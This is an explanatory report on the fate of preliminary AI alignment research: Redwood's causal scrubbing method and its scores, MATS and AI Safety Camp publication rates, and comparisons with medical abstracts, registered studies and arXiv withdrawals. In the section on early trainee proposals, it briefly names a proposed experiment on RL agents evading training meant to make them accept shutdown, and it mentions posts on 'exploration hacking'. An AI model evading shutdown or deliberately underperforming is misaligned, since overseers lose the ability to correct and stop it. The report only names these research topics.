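The correction was well received. In a comment for LessWrong's yearly review, in which users reassess older posts, one reader called the project reasonable and praised the team for not continuing to present its research in a positive light. The reader had been glad to see that people on the forum could overstate a result, admit it and move on. The reader also credited Redwood with making no similar errors since, but this is one person's impression and would be hard to check.

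## Projects for which no finished paper can be found

Redwood Research published a paper on its injury classifier before it announced the end of that work, but it never published one on another of its projects from 2022. *Causal Scrubbing* is the main post in a series of four that introduces a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network. The team did not call the work preliminary, so the posts are not strictly interim reports, but they are a good test of whether the lack of a paper means that a team abandoned the project.

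### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Researchers who explain part of a network often check the explanation by ablation, disabling something inside the model to see whether its performance changes. In 2022, most teams designed a new check for each explanation. Redwood wanted one procedure that would give nearly any explanation a single score.

The method relies on the fact that an explanation also implies what does not matter. In Redwood's example, a model reads three numbers and gives a yes-or-no answer. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. The third number and a further part, C, are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is yes, a test could go as follows:

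1. D should depend only on whether either of the first two numbers is greater than 3. The program therefore picks a random input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, it picks an input that matches (8, 0, 4) on the first check, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, it picks one that matches on the second check, which fails because 0 is not greater than 3. This could be (7, 2, 6). For C, any input will do.
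3. It runs A with 4 as the first number and takes the other two numbers from a random input, since A should ignore them. It runs B in the same way, with 2 as the second number.
4. D combines the resulting activations into an answer, which the program compares with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the explanation is correct, the model still outputs yes, because 4 is greater than 3. Suppose instead that A checks whether the first number is greater than 5. The normal model still gets (5, 6, 7) right, because B detects the 6. But the scrubbed model outputs no, because A receives a 4 and B receives a 2. This mistake counts against the explanation.

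The program does this for many inputs and averages the loss, a measure of the model's error. The score for the parenthesis model described below is

recovered performance = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_normal)

Here L_normal is the loss of the unchanged model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is the loss with the correct answers in random order. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the average loss.

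Many earlier ablations set activations to zero or to their average. Redwood objected that this tests the wrong claim. An activation may carry no useful information about the current input while later layers still depend on its size being normal. An activation from another input has the usual properties but no connection to the right answer.

### High scores, low scores and what they mean

The first test used a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to Redwood's explanation, two of the model's attention heads check that the string opens correctly and has as many opening as closing parentheses, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The team then added one claim about how the first two heads do this and another about the third. With only one claim added, the explanation recovered 88% or 84% of the model's performance, depending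 on the claim. With both, it recovered 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, in this case involving up to 51 different inputs at once, so it has more chances to fail.

The second test was about induction, a simple kind of pattern completion. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, the model predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". In the simplest explanation, a head in the first layer records which word came before each word, and a head in the second layer uses this record to find what followed "Ada" last time. This explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. When the team allowed for more routes through the model, such as comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one, the figure rose to 86%.

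A high score does not prove that an explanation is right. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot tell which one the model uses. Redwood acknowledged this weakness, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also mentions it. Other researchers, using code and computing power from Redwood, tested the method in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* and found wrong explanations that passed because errors cancelled out. For example, if scrubbing swaps a loss of 0.2 on one input with a loss of 0.4 on another, the average is unchanged and the score is 100%, although the model now behaves differently on both inputs.

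Low scores turned out to be hard to interpret too. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote in a comment that the biggest regret about the project was having thought they knew what the numbers meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores were too low for that, but nobody could say whether such explanations were nearly good enough or practically useless. (The comment puts the scores for the two explanations at around 20% and 50%, well below the best figures in the main post, and does not explain the difference.)

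### A method that others cite like a paper

An earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, exists as a long PDF. It already described the text as a sequence whose sections could be read in any order, so the team probably had forum posts in mind before it published. The main post's requested citation lists it as a 2022 Alignment Forum publication. A search of arXiv found no paper on causal scrubbing by this team.

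Academic authors have cited the posts instead. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) devotes a section to causal scrubbing. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theory paper, restates the method formally, and its journal version (Geiger, 2025) lists causal scrubbing among the methods that the theory unifies. In October 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) still cited the forum post by its web address.

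Ahmad and colleagues also raise a problem with ablations in general, including the swaps that causal scrubbing uses. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 when the model reads a true statement and 0 when it reads the false counterpart. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2, so setting the neuron to 0 reverses its signal when the aim was to remove it. The paper places every replacement value v on a scale:

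λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint and Δ, the counterpart's value minus the original value, is −4. The scale runs from +1 for an unchanged signal through 0 for a neutral one to −1 for a reversed one. A replacement value of 3 gives 0.5. The position of a value taken from another input should depend on that input, so two similar-looking swaps can remove very different amounts of signal. Causal scrubbing averages over many swaps, which reduces the problem but does not control it.

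Part of the project did continue in a paper. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) says that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues simplified the approach in 2023 by no longer requiring an explanation for every part of the model. Their paper is at least a partial successor, since it shares a method with causal scrubbing and Goldowsky-Dill was one of causal scrubbing's eight authors. According to one of ACDC's authors, causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, an automated search for the parts of a model that perform a task.

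According to a review that one of the causal scrubbing authors later posted under the main post, the project mainly produced negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to drop the field a few months later. The author called the project a solid contribution and its score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but was glad Redwood had dropped the field and wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations of models.

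The author thought few people had built on the method because it was moderately annoying to implement and made explanations look bad. The difficulty of implementing it was real but not enormous, since one reader wrote a basic version over a weekend. Another commenter listed several uses of the method, and the author conceded the point. One use was to check an explanation of how small models do modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up quite well.

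The review refers readers to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Neel Nanda and two of the causal scrubbing authors. One participant argued that current work explains too little of models' performance to be close to its more ambitious goals, though results from dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders) had been encouraging.

On the completion scale, causal scrubbing therefore counts as an announced stop with a partial continuation. Others still cite the method, so "abandoned" would describe it poorly. The lack of a finished paper did have drawbacks. The team forgot to cite closely related work from Stanford that they knew well, and a reader had to point out the similarity. A referee might have caught this before publication. The authors' later doubts are also easy to overlook because they appear in the comments, while the main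 text still ends with the expectation that causal scrubbing will be a big part of Redwood's future interpretability work.

### Three early proposals from trainees

Trainees' projects usually leave fewer traces than this. LessWrong's index of MATS posts contains several that announce work in their titles. The three earliest whose titles present a plan for a particular project or set of experiments, leaving out broad research directions and summaries of other people's proposals, are these:

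- *Project proposal: Testing the IBP definition of agent*, from 9 August 2022. IBP stands for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents.
- *Experiment Idea: RL Agents Evading Learned Shutdownability*, from 16 January 2023. The title suggests an experiment on whether agents that learn by trial and error can escape training that makes them accept being switched off.
- *[RFC] Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, from 25 January 2023. RFC means "request for comments", and the paper in the title describes a way to find out from a model's activations what it treats as true, without labelled examples.

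A title search of the rest of the index, which runs to July 2026, found no successor to any of these proposals. Several posts on infra-Bayesian theory followed the first, including a mostly critical review in February 2023, but none has a test of the definition in its title. The closest match for the second is a 2025 post on changing the goals of a toy agent. *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* appeared four weeks after the third and could be related, but the title is not enough to tell.

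A title search that finds no later paper is very weak evidence that the work stopped. The same search would miss the paper that followed the 2024 report on goal-directedness, because the index contains no post with "goal drift" in its title. The search works better when authors keep the same key words. Three posts with "exploration hacking" in their titles appeared in July 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, so anyone who knows the first can find the others.

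It is fair to list the three proposals as "no successor found in the MATS index". Calling them silently abandoned would require a wider search, through the authors' later work, the papers that cite the posts, and arXiv. The authors would also have to have promised to do the work, and an "experiment idea" or a request for comments may instead be an offer to anyone who wants to take it up.

### Why projects stop

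The best-documented reason for the lack of a finished paper is a disappointing result. The clearest case is causal scrubbing, where an author has said that the team decided to leave the field because of the scores. The method was meant to show whether explanations were any good, so an unfavourable result can still be a good outcome for such a project.

Another reason a project may have no finished paper is that the researchers found a better idea. Redwood, for example, dropped the injury classifier for simpler tasks. The author who reviewed causal scrubbing had likewise come to prefer judging research on model internals by whether a technique helps with practical tasks, such as detecting when someone has tampered with a measurement.

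Researchers also change jobs. Everyone who wrote the 2022 sparse autoencoder report left Conjecture, and critics of Redwood noted in 2023 that two of the causal scrubbing authors had left the organization. Outsiders took up the first project, and Redwood had its own reasons for dropping interpretability, so neither case shows that departures alone ended a project.

Lack of time is hard to document as a reason for abandoning a project. Sharkey and his coauthors mentioned it in their April 2023 update, but other people continued their project. Many more projects probably end for this reason than the public record suggests, since someone without time to finish a project may not take the time to announce that it has ended.

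Some work never becomes a paper because it has already served its purpose. According to the same critics, Redwood had never made a significant part of its research public. They thought Redwood was doing much of this research to decide what to work on next, and a team has little reason to write up such research once it has decided. They also suspected that Redwood held some of it back because it was weak.

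### The hours between a post and a paper

Even authors with a good result may not want to do the extra work. In a LessWrong discussion about whether more alignment posts belong on arXiv, several people estimated how long it had taken them:

| Work | Time for the original | Extra time for the paper |
|---|---|---|
| A conceptual post on why people study the foundations of agency | Probably under 20 hours of writing | 89 logged hours, plus 20 to 60 by a colleague |
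| A post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 of discussion | About 100 hours |
| A series of posts from a large modelling project | 1,000 to 3,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of paid editing |

Most of the time goes into the text, and very little into the submission. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. For the conceptual paper, the colleague thought the additional writing, figures and citations had been worthwhile, but not the more scholarly style or the struggle with page margins.

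Redwood's critics estimated that writing up research takes perhaps 10 to 20% of a project's time. That estimate fits large projects better than short ones, since turning the post into the conceptual paper took several times as long as writing the post. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week has 400 to 480 hours in the main programme, so 100 hours of conversion would take more than a fifth of that time. An interim report on experiments would probably take longer to convert, since none of the three examples in the table required repeating or extending experiments.

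arXiv may also reject the paper despite the extra work. One researcher submitted a well-regarded post as a simple PDF, and arXiv's moderators rejected it as a blog post. He paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the usual format for such papers, but arXiv rejected that version too. Another author hired help to convert a series of posts and, after arXiv rejected the result, put it on a different server.

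One participant in the discussion advised against submitting anything that took less than 300 hours, and warned that a person's first research project usually won't be good enough. By this standard, many trainees should not expect to have a preprint after twelve weeks. A project's absence from arXiv may therefore have more to do with the server's standards, or the authors' guess about them, than with what happened to the research.

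Researchers who do make the effort can gain readers. The Goodhart paper received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more later. But two newer papers by the same author, put on arXiv in the year before the discussion, had no citations on Google yet.

### Dropping a project with and without notice

There is a strong case for dropping weak projects. A team that spends a hundred hours polishing a result nobody needs cannot spend them on its next idea, and readers then have one more unimportant paper to sort through. Redwood's critics found fault with much of what it did, but they commended its willingness to change course when an approach was not working. They had seen other groups, especially in universities, cling to poor research plans. (They also thought that Redwood could have avoided some of its abrupt changes by consulting more senior researchers before it expanded a project.)

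A team that abandons a project risks giving up on something that would have worked. The first sparse autoencoder report described poor results on a language model, which later work attributed partly to too little training. The team could reasonably have stopped there, but because the report was public and described the failure in detail, others could have continued the work anyway. A team that is unsure whether to go on can limit the damage from a wrong decision by publishing what it has.

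These arguments justify stopping a project, but not without telling readers. A few sentences at the top of a post take minutes to write. If thirty people later read a post that promises more, and each spends twenty minutes looking for the sequel, they lose ten hours in total. If a team of four spends four 40-hour weeks repeating a failed experiment because nobody mentioned the failure, it loses 640 hours.

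Authors have understandable reasons for saying nothing. Often they drift into other work without deciding to stop, and an announcement would feel premature while they still hope to return. They can still describe the project's current state without making a decision, for instance by writing that they have done no work on it since March and that others are welcome to take over.

The most useful part of a notice that a project has stopped is the reason. If the researchers ran out of time, the idea may still be good, but if they tried three versions and none worked, others can look elsewhere or try a fourth. Without a reason, readers may take a busy author's silence for a negative result and avoid a promising question.

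A notice also has to be where readers will see it. The author who reviewed causal scrubbing believed that the project's negative results had had little influence on other people's work. A note at the top of the main post, like the one Redwood added to its post on the injury classifier, would at least reach readers who still come to it from new papers.

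## How many projects lead to papers

A reader who finds an old interim report with neither a sequel nor a notice may wonder how common this is. The number that would answer the question is the share of interim reports that have a finished successor:

completion rate = interim reports with a finished successor / all interim reports old enough to have one

To calculate how many interim reports lead to papers, someone would have to list reports regardless of what became of them, decide how many years to allow, and look for a paper that followed from each one. Nobody seems to have done this. A search of the web and arXiv found nothing closer than *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which describes an unfinished study of at least 30 alignment papers. That study examines how published papers handle things like uncertainty and worst-case tests, and does not track what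 becomes of posts.

The reports by Conjecture, Stefan, Arike's team and Engels all led to papers. These four are not a reliable basis for estimating how often interim reports do so, because a report with a well-known follow-up is much easier to find and write about than one that nobody continued.

### Fellows with a publication

The best available figures concern people. For MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the analysts combined a tracker of former fellows' publications with the fellows' applications. They counted how many fellows in each cohort had at least one publication:

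| Programme | Cohort ending in ".0" | Cohort ending in ".1" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | no entry | 12 of 87 (14%) |

In the eight cohorts from 5.0 to 8.1, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had published something. The rate for cohort 9.0 was 14%, but its fellows had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for cohort 6.0. MATS therefore warns against comparing the raw rates.

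The analysis does not explain the cohorts ending in ".1", but they are probably the funded extensions that follow the main programme. If so, a fellow who stayed on after 8.0 would appear only in 8.1, because the table counts each fellow once, under the latest cohort. This would explain why 8.1 is so much larger than 8.0, since most fellows who apply for an extension get one, and why there was no 9.1 yet.

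If so, 134 of the 179 fellows with an extension had published (75%), compared with 69 of the 116 without one (59%) in programmes 5 to 8. The extra months may well have helped, but fellows whose projects are going well are probably also more likely to apply for and get an extension, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra time contributes.

The website with the analysis lists no author or publisher. Its front page, MATS (2026), dates the work to 10 May 2026 and contains advice on selecting fellows for that autumn. Someone at MATS or working for it presumably wrote the analysis, because it uses anonymised applications and mentors' evaluations that outsiders would not normally have. The analysis is about how to choose applicants, and the publication counts are more or less a by-product.

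The figures also don't quite match. The tracker has 584 entries for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0, but the table covers only 382 fellows. Double entries could explain most of the difference. If all 179 extension fellows also have an entry for the main programme, that makes 561 entries. A few people may also have attended two programmes. A second table in the same analysis gives 13 published fellows in cohort 9.0 instead of 12, and 18 of 26 in cohort 7.0 instead of 19 of 27. These discrepancies barely change the rates.

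The fifth programme has a more important gap. MATS had 63 fellows (then called scholars) that winter, but the table lists only 51 under 5.0 and 5.1. Some of the other 12 may have come back for a later programme, where the table would count them. If the tracker left out all 12 because they had published nothing, the rate for the fifth programme would be 52% instead of 65%.

It is also unclear what the tracker counts as a publication. It records citations, so it probably counts mostly papers, but some of these may be unrelated to a fellow's project at MATS. The analysts also built models to predict who would publish, which ranked a fellow who had published above one who had not about 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested the models on the same fellows they had used to build them, so the real figure is probably lower. In the two most recent cohorts they modelled,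 8.0 and 9.0, the best predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications. The 69% therefore partly reflects MATS admitting people who already publish.

### Why a count of people is not a count of posts

Suppose four fellows work on one project and publish a paper together, while four others each post an interim report and then drop the work. Half of the eight people have published, but only one of the five projects has led to a paper. A 2025 project at the AI Safety Camp, another training programme, had 23 team members, so a single paper could make all 23 published authors.

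The same thing happens when one person has several projects. A fellow who posts three interim reports and finishes one counts as published, although the other two have no follow-up paper. A fellow who drops a MATS project and publishes on something else in the next job may count too.

Counting people can also understate how often projects lead to papers. Three people wrote Conjecture's 2022 report, but only one of them worked on the paper that followed. Counting people for this project alone would give one success and two failures, even though the report led to a paper. On balance, the share of people who published is probably higher than the share of posts that were finished, because team papers and repeated attempts raise the first figure and are common in this field.

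The number of papers counted also depends on how long after a project the count is made. A count six months after the summer 2024 programme would have left out the technical report on goal drift, but one at the end of 2024 would have included the LASR Labs papers on activation plateaus.

### What alumni reported

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024. Of the 72 who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%.

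The 68% is almost identical to the tracker's 69% only by coincidence. The survey covered earlier programmes and counted forum posts as publications, so the 68% would include someone whose only output was an interim report on LessWrong. The survey is therefore close to useless for estimating how many such posts lead to papers, though it shows how much of the alumni's work appears on the forum.

The survey drew replies from 46% of the alumni, so about 85 of roughly 157 did not answer. The true publication rate would be 31% if none of those 85 had published and 85% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are probably more willing to answer a survey about their careers. MATS ran another voluntary survey in 2025 and advises reading its results as an upper bound because it attracted engaged and successful alumni. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery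 (7.0–10.0)* summarizes that survey's 123 replies and calls publications "common" but gives no rate.

Of the alumni who responded, 78% thought a publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These figures rest on respondents' guesses about what they would have done otherwise, which nobody can check.

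In a group this small, a few people can change a percentage substantially. MATS first reported that 7% of survey respondents were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). It then removed two people who had not finished one of the four programmes and explained that another two had replied too late to count. The correction lowered the figure to 1.4%, or one person out of 72.

### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

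The AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is a part-time online programme in which project leads recruit small teams. When its organisers asked for donations on LessWrong before the tenth edition, a critic objected that the camp produced very few papers. All but two of the papers on its fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two newer papers had appeared in a journal the critic considered second-tier, and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic thought this was a poor result for an edition with 52 participants, especially since the two most recent groups had both had time to publish.

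A former participant pointed out that the page listed only eight papers. Six were from the camp's first four years (1.5 a year) and two from the next two years (1 a year), and with such small numbers the difference could easily be chance. The former participant also doubted that paper counts track a programme's quality at all, and had found the camp excellent despite its short publication list.

The organisers replied mainly that the list of eight papers covered direct results of camp projects and left out what participants published afterwards. One organiser gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who attended the camp, later mentored the goal-directedness project at MATS, and has since published a good deal. The organisers also had a list of about 50 research outputs, including forum posts. They said they had never pushed teams towards selective journals and conferences, because the camp is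 meant to let newcomers try out research.

The critic accepted part of this and suggested adding up the research that recent participants later produced, but did not have time to do it. Outside consultants paid by the camp instead estimated that it created one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. The critic thought this was the wrong measure, because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work.

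Differences in effort also make the rates hard to compare. The critic compared a camp team's forum post with one of his own, which took him nine weeks of full-time work and which he considered not quite good enough to publish. He estimated that the team had put in 24 full-time weeks. A member of the team corrected this to between 12 and 15, and recalled working about 10 hours a week. Over 12 weeks that comes to 120 hours, compared with 400 to 480 for a full-time MATS fellow, so counting papers per participant makes the camp look worse than counting papers per hour would.

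The critic was right that few camp projects had led to papers, but the organisers were right that this is a bad way to judge a programme for beginners. The critic's figure is more relevant to the question of what becomes of unfinished projects, though nobody divided the number of papers by the number of projects.

AI Safety Camp (2025) published a summary of each project from its tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025. One team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation and submitted a paper to AAAI, an AI conference. Another submitted its work on detecting deception to a workshop after about six weeks, then continued the experiments. A team of 23 studying how models process series of numbers reported intermediate results and planned to keep checking them. A team investigating the errors of sparse autoencoders got stuck while training one of its tools and proposed a specific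 way for others to proceed. A project on virtuous AI systems announced at least three papers.

These summaries are close to a ready-made list of interim reports and the promises made in them, and someone could follow up on each report. They would first have to decide which projects to include. Some teams handed out flyers in San Francisco or designed a course on legal liability, and it would be unfair to count those projects as research that never became a paper.

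### Conference abstracts

Other sciences have studied similar questions for much longer. Medical researchers often present results at a conference as a short abstract before they write the full article. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (Scherer, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2018) combined 425 studies of how many such abstracts led to full articles. Each study checked for full articles at least two years after the conference. Together, the studies covered 307,028 abstracts, mostly from medicine and related fields. Researchers had published 37.3% of them in full.

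That figure mixes old abstracts with fairly recent ones, some of which will still become articles. *A third of all abstracts*, a small Danish study of abstracts from a yearly emergency medicine conference, shows the effect. It found articles for 6 of the 19 abstracts from 2009 and 12 of the 44 from 2010, but for only 6 of the 55 from 2011. The 2011 abstracts were less than 18 months old, and the study left them out of its main analysis.

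Survival analysis, a statistical method that researchers originally used for death rates, corrects for this. It asks in each period what share of the still unpublished projects gets published, and only counts projects that someone has followed for that long. Suppose researchers have followed 50 projects for two years and another 50 for one year. In the first year, 20 of the 100 lead to papers, 10 from each group. In the second year, only the 40 unfinished projects from the older group are still under observation, and 10 of them lead to papers. A simple count gives 30 out of 100. The corrected estimate for two years is

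1 − (1 − 20/100) · (1 − 10/40) = 1 − 0.8 · 0.75 = 40%

With this method, Scherer and colleagues estimated that 46.4% of abstracts lead to a full article within ten years. For randomised and controlled trials, which are large and expensive studies of treatments, the estimate was 68.7%. *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?*, a later article by members of the same team, reports that the ten-year figures come from the 181 studies that recorded when each article appeared. So more than half of the abstracts probably never lead to a full article, and following them for longer would not change that share much.

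The abstracts that led to articles were also a biased selection. Abstracts that reported a statistically significant result were 31% more likely to lead to an article than the others. Talks were 46% more likely to do so than posters, and abstracts accepted by the conference were 65% more likely than rejected ones. If the same bias exists in alignment research, someone who reads only the finished papers will think the projects went better than they did. Nobody has measured this for interim reports, but it would be surprising if they were an exception.

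The rate also varied with who did the counting. Studies written in English by researchers from English-speaking countries found that 52.2% of abstracts had led to articles, compared with an average of 31.9% over all studies in the same analysis. Scherer and colleagues suggest that work from other countries is underrepresented in the literature. Whatever the cause, the rate for one group of abstracts may be far from the rate for another. Scherer and colleagues also judged that 353 of the 425 studies had at least one serious weakness, such as a poor method for matching abstracts to articles, but leaving out the studies with a high overall risk of bias hardly changed the results.

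### Registered studies

Conference abstracts already contain results, so registered studies are closer to those interim reports that contain little more than a plan and a first experiment. Many psychologists record a study's plan on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public website, before they collect the data. They can keep the plan private for up to four years, after which the OSF makes it public.

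Ensinck and Lakens, in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, used this rule to find projects that would otherwise be invisible. They examined 169 studies that researchers had registered by November 2017. At least four years later, the researchers had publicly shared 104 of them, or 61.5%. For the whole registry, Ensinck and Lakens estimated that 5,316 of 9,172 studies, or 58%, had been shared. With a sample of 169, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

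One reviewer, van den Akker, in *PREreview of An Inception Cohort Study*, called this use of the OSF's rule clever. The design's great advantage is that the list of projects was complete before anyone knew how they would turn out, so a researcher who quietly gave up a study in 2018 could not take it off the list.

Ensinck and Lakens also asked researchers by email why they had not shared their studies. The most common reasons were practical problems, such as lack of time and job changes. Null results and rejection by reviewers were less common.

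The comparison with alignment research is still loose. Someone who registers a study has usually committed to a specific experiment, while an interim report may only propose an idea. Registering a study also doesn't require publishing any results, whereas someone who posts an interim report has already shared something. If readers are content with the forum post, the researcher has less reason to write a paper.

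### Preprints in computer science

Alignment papers mostly belong to computer science, so the preprints of that field are the closest comparison by subject. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, took 141,961 computer science preprints that authors had posted on arXiv from 2008 to 2017. They searched for peer-reviewed versions in three steps:

1. For 28.7% of the preprints, arXiv's own records named the publication.
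2. For another 37.0%, a bibliographic database contained a publication with the same title and the original first author among its authors.
3. For a further 11.4%, a language model judged that a publication with a different title was the same work.

The total is 77%. The last step matters most for interim reports, because their successors often have new titles. One preprint in the study had a different title in each of its four versions. It began as a paper on multi-task learning for finding rectal cancer in images and ended as *Reducing the Model Variance of Rectal Cancer Segmentation Network*.

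The language model was not very accurate, judging 78% of title pairs correctly in a test. Most of its errors were probably missed matches, because the method automatically rejects a pair if the preprint's first author is not among the other paper's authors, and the false pairs in the test never had an author in common. The test therefore could not measure how often the method confuses two different papers by the same person. The 11.4% could be too low or too high.

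Two features of the study push the rate up. Lin and colleagues included papers that had already been published when they were posted to arXiv. Also, a preprint is normally a complete manuscript, while most interim reports still need work to become one. If, hypothetically, half of all interim reports led to a preprint and 77% of those preprints passed peer review, only about 39% of the reports would become peer-reviewed papers.

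The publication rate also fell during the decade. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the rapid growth of arXiv, where the yearly number of computer science preprints rose from under 5,000 to over 30,000. Short follow-up may also explain part of the decline, because they collected their data in the second half of 2019, when the newest preprints were less than two years old.

Half of the preprints without a peer-reviewed version had at most one citation, compared with a median of 10 for the others. But there were exceptions, such as a 2012 preprint on ADADELTA, a method for training neural networks, which had over 3,000 citations.

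| Starting point | What counts as finished | Time allowed | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference abstracts, mostly medical | A full article | At least 2 years | 37% |
| The same, estimated with survival analysis | A full article | 10 years | 46% |
| Trials among these abstracts, same method | A full article | 10 years | 69% |
| Studies registered on the OSF | Any public sharing of the study | At least 4 years | 58 to 62% |
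| Computer science preprints on arXiv | A peer-reviewed publication | About 1.5 to 11 years | 77% |

The rates rise roughly with the amount of work already done. Interim reports probably belong in the lower half of this range, since many come from short programmes and describe a few weeks of work. A reasonable starting guess is that between a third and a half of them lead to a finished paper within a few years, but this is based only on analogy with other fields, and the true figure could be much lower or higher.

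### How someone could count

A proper count would not be especially hard. Ensinck and Lakens's method would suit interim reports well, because forum posts are dated and LessWrong already has an index of MATS posts. Someone could take every post in the index from 2022 and 2023 that its authors described as preliminary, and count how many led to a paper within three years.

Finding the posts' successors would take most of the time, because a title search alone would underestimate the rate. Writing to the authors would help, but those who finished something would probably be more likely to reply, as in the alumni surveys. So it would be better to search for every post's successor in the same way first, and use the replies only to fill gaps.

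If the true rate is near 50%, a sample of 100 posts would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That would be enough to tell whether most interim reports lead to papers or only a small minority do. At an hour per post, the count would take one person two or three weeks.

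## How often authors correct or withdraw preliminary claims

There are some rough counts of project completion, but a search of the web and arXiv found no count of how often alignment researchers correct or retract their posts. LessWrong's tag *Updated Beliefs* groups posts in which people describe a general view they have given up and why. It could be a place to start, but it covers only posts that someone thought to tag, and it doesn't provide the total number of claims needed to calculate a rate.

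### Corrections that are hard to find

Calculating a rate would require a fixed list of posts and every public correction of them. The posts are fairly easy to get. In the comments under *LessWrong FAQ*, a member of the site's team points to an API for downloading them, but warns that putting all the posts and comments together correctly would be a hassle.

Corrections are hard to count because authors can change a claim without adding a note. Finding those changes requires comparing stored revisions and deciding which differences matter. Authors can also hide a post by turning it back into a draft. If authors hide five of 100 posts and add update notes to another five, someone who starts from today's public posts will find five corrections among 95 posts and miss the five hidden ones. Starting from a list saved before the posts were hidden would avoid this problem.

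The EA Forum, which runs on an offshoot of LessWrong's software, has similar rules. Its users can edit a post or move it back to draft but cannot delete it, according to *Why I will not be participating in the draft amnesty*. They can also retract a comment, which strikes through the text but leaves it readable. *Forum update*, a post by the site's team, describes this option only for comments. A researcher who wants to retract a whole post has to improvise, for example by adding a line at the top or changing the title, so a search for one standard label would miss most of these retractions.

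Authors also publish many corrections separately from the original claim. Jeremy Gillen, a former MATS fellow, published one as a "quick take", a short note that LessWrong puts on a single page with the user's other notes. After MATS, he had believed that language models were safe as long as developers gave them little reinforcement learning (training by reward). He thought of such models as simulators, which imitate the writers of their training text and have no goals of their own. He therefore believed developers could turn them into superhuman helpers with a little extra training, and had said so in a public presentation to people learning about alignment.

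He now thinks this was wrong. Today's models can be useful without pursuing goals, and he had assumed the same would be true of models that can do research. He argues that such a model has to choose actions because of the outcomes they lead to, or it could not deal with new obstacles, and that it therefore has goals of some kind, however little reinforcement learning it received.

Gillen disowned a view rather than an experimental result, but his quick take shows why corrections are hard to count. People who heard his presentation have no link from it to the quick take. He had earlier helped write a long post meant to explain the mistake, but he felt it tried to do too many other things. Searching titles for retractions would find neither the quick take nor the post.

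Whether Gillen corrected an error is debatable. One commenter welcomed the note, saying they had met many people who held the same mistaken view. Another thought Gillen's new view was probably further from the truth than his old one. Someone counting corrections can record that an author publicly changed their mind, but would need separate evidence that the first claim was wrong.

### Papers withdrawn from arXiv

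Withdrawals from arXiv are much easier to count because the server marks them. For *WithdrarXiv* (2024), Rao, Young and colleagues worked with arXiv to list every paper withdrawn by September 2024, over 14,000 in total. They used a language model to sort the reasons given in the public comments into ten categories. The model's labels mostly matched the ones they assigned by hand to 1,620 comments.

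The most common reason for withdrawal was a serious error in facts or methods, with 6,018 cases, or about 40%. In another 3,143 cases the work was incomplete or still in progress, in 2,843 it had become part of another publication, and in 136 the reason was plagiarism.

arXiv held about 2.6 million papers in late 2024, so authors or administrators had withdrawn roughly one in 190, and roughly one in 430 because of a serious error. The rates that Rao and colleagues give for single fields are higher: 1.3% in machine learning, 1.5% in computer vision, 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry. All four are well above the average for the whole server, perhaps because of a different way of counting, so the ranking is safer to use than the exact figures.

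The sixfold difference in withdrawal rates between geometry and machine learning does not measure how careless researchers are in each field. A gap in a proof can leave a mathematics paper with no result, and its author then has little choice but to withdraw it. Someone who finds a flaw in an experiment can often rerun the experiment, weaken the claim and post a new version, which does not count as a withdrawal.

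The error category probably also misses some errors. One author explained that "most of the (correct) portion" of a paper had gone into another one, which implies that part of the original was incorrect, but Rao and colleagues use this comment as an example of absorbed work.

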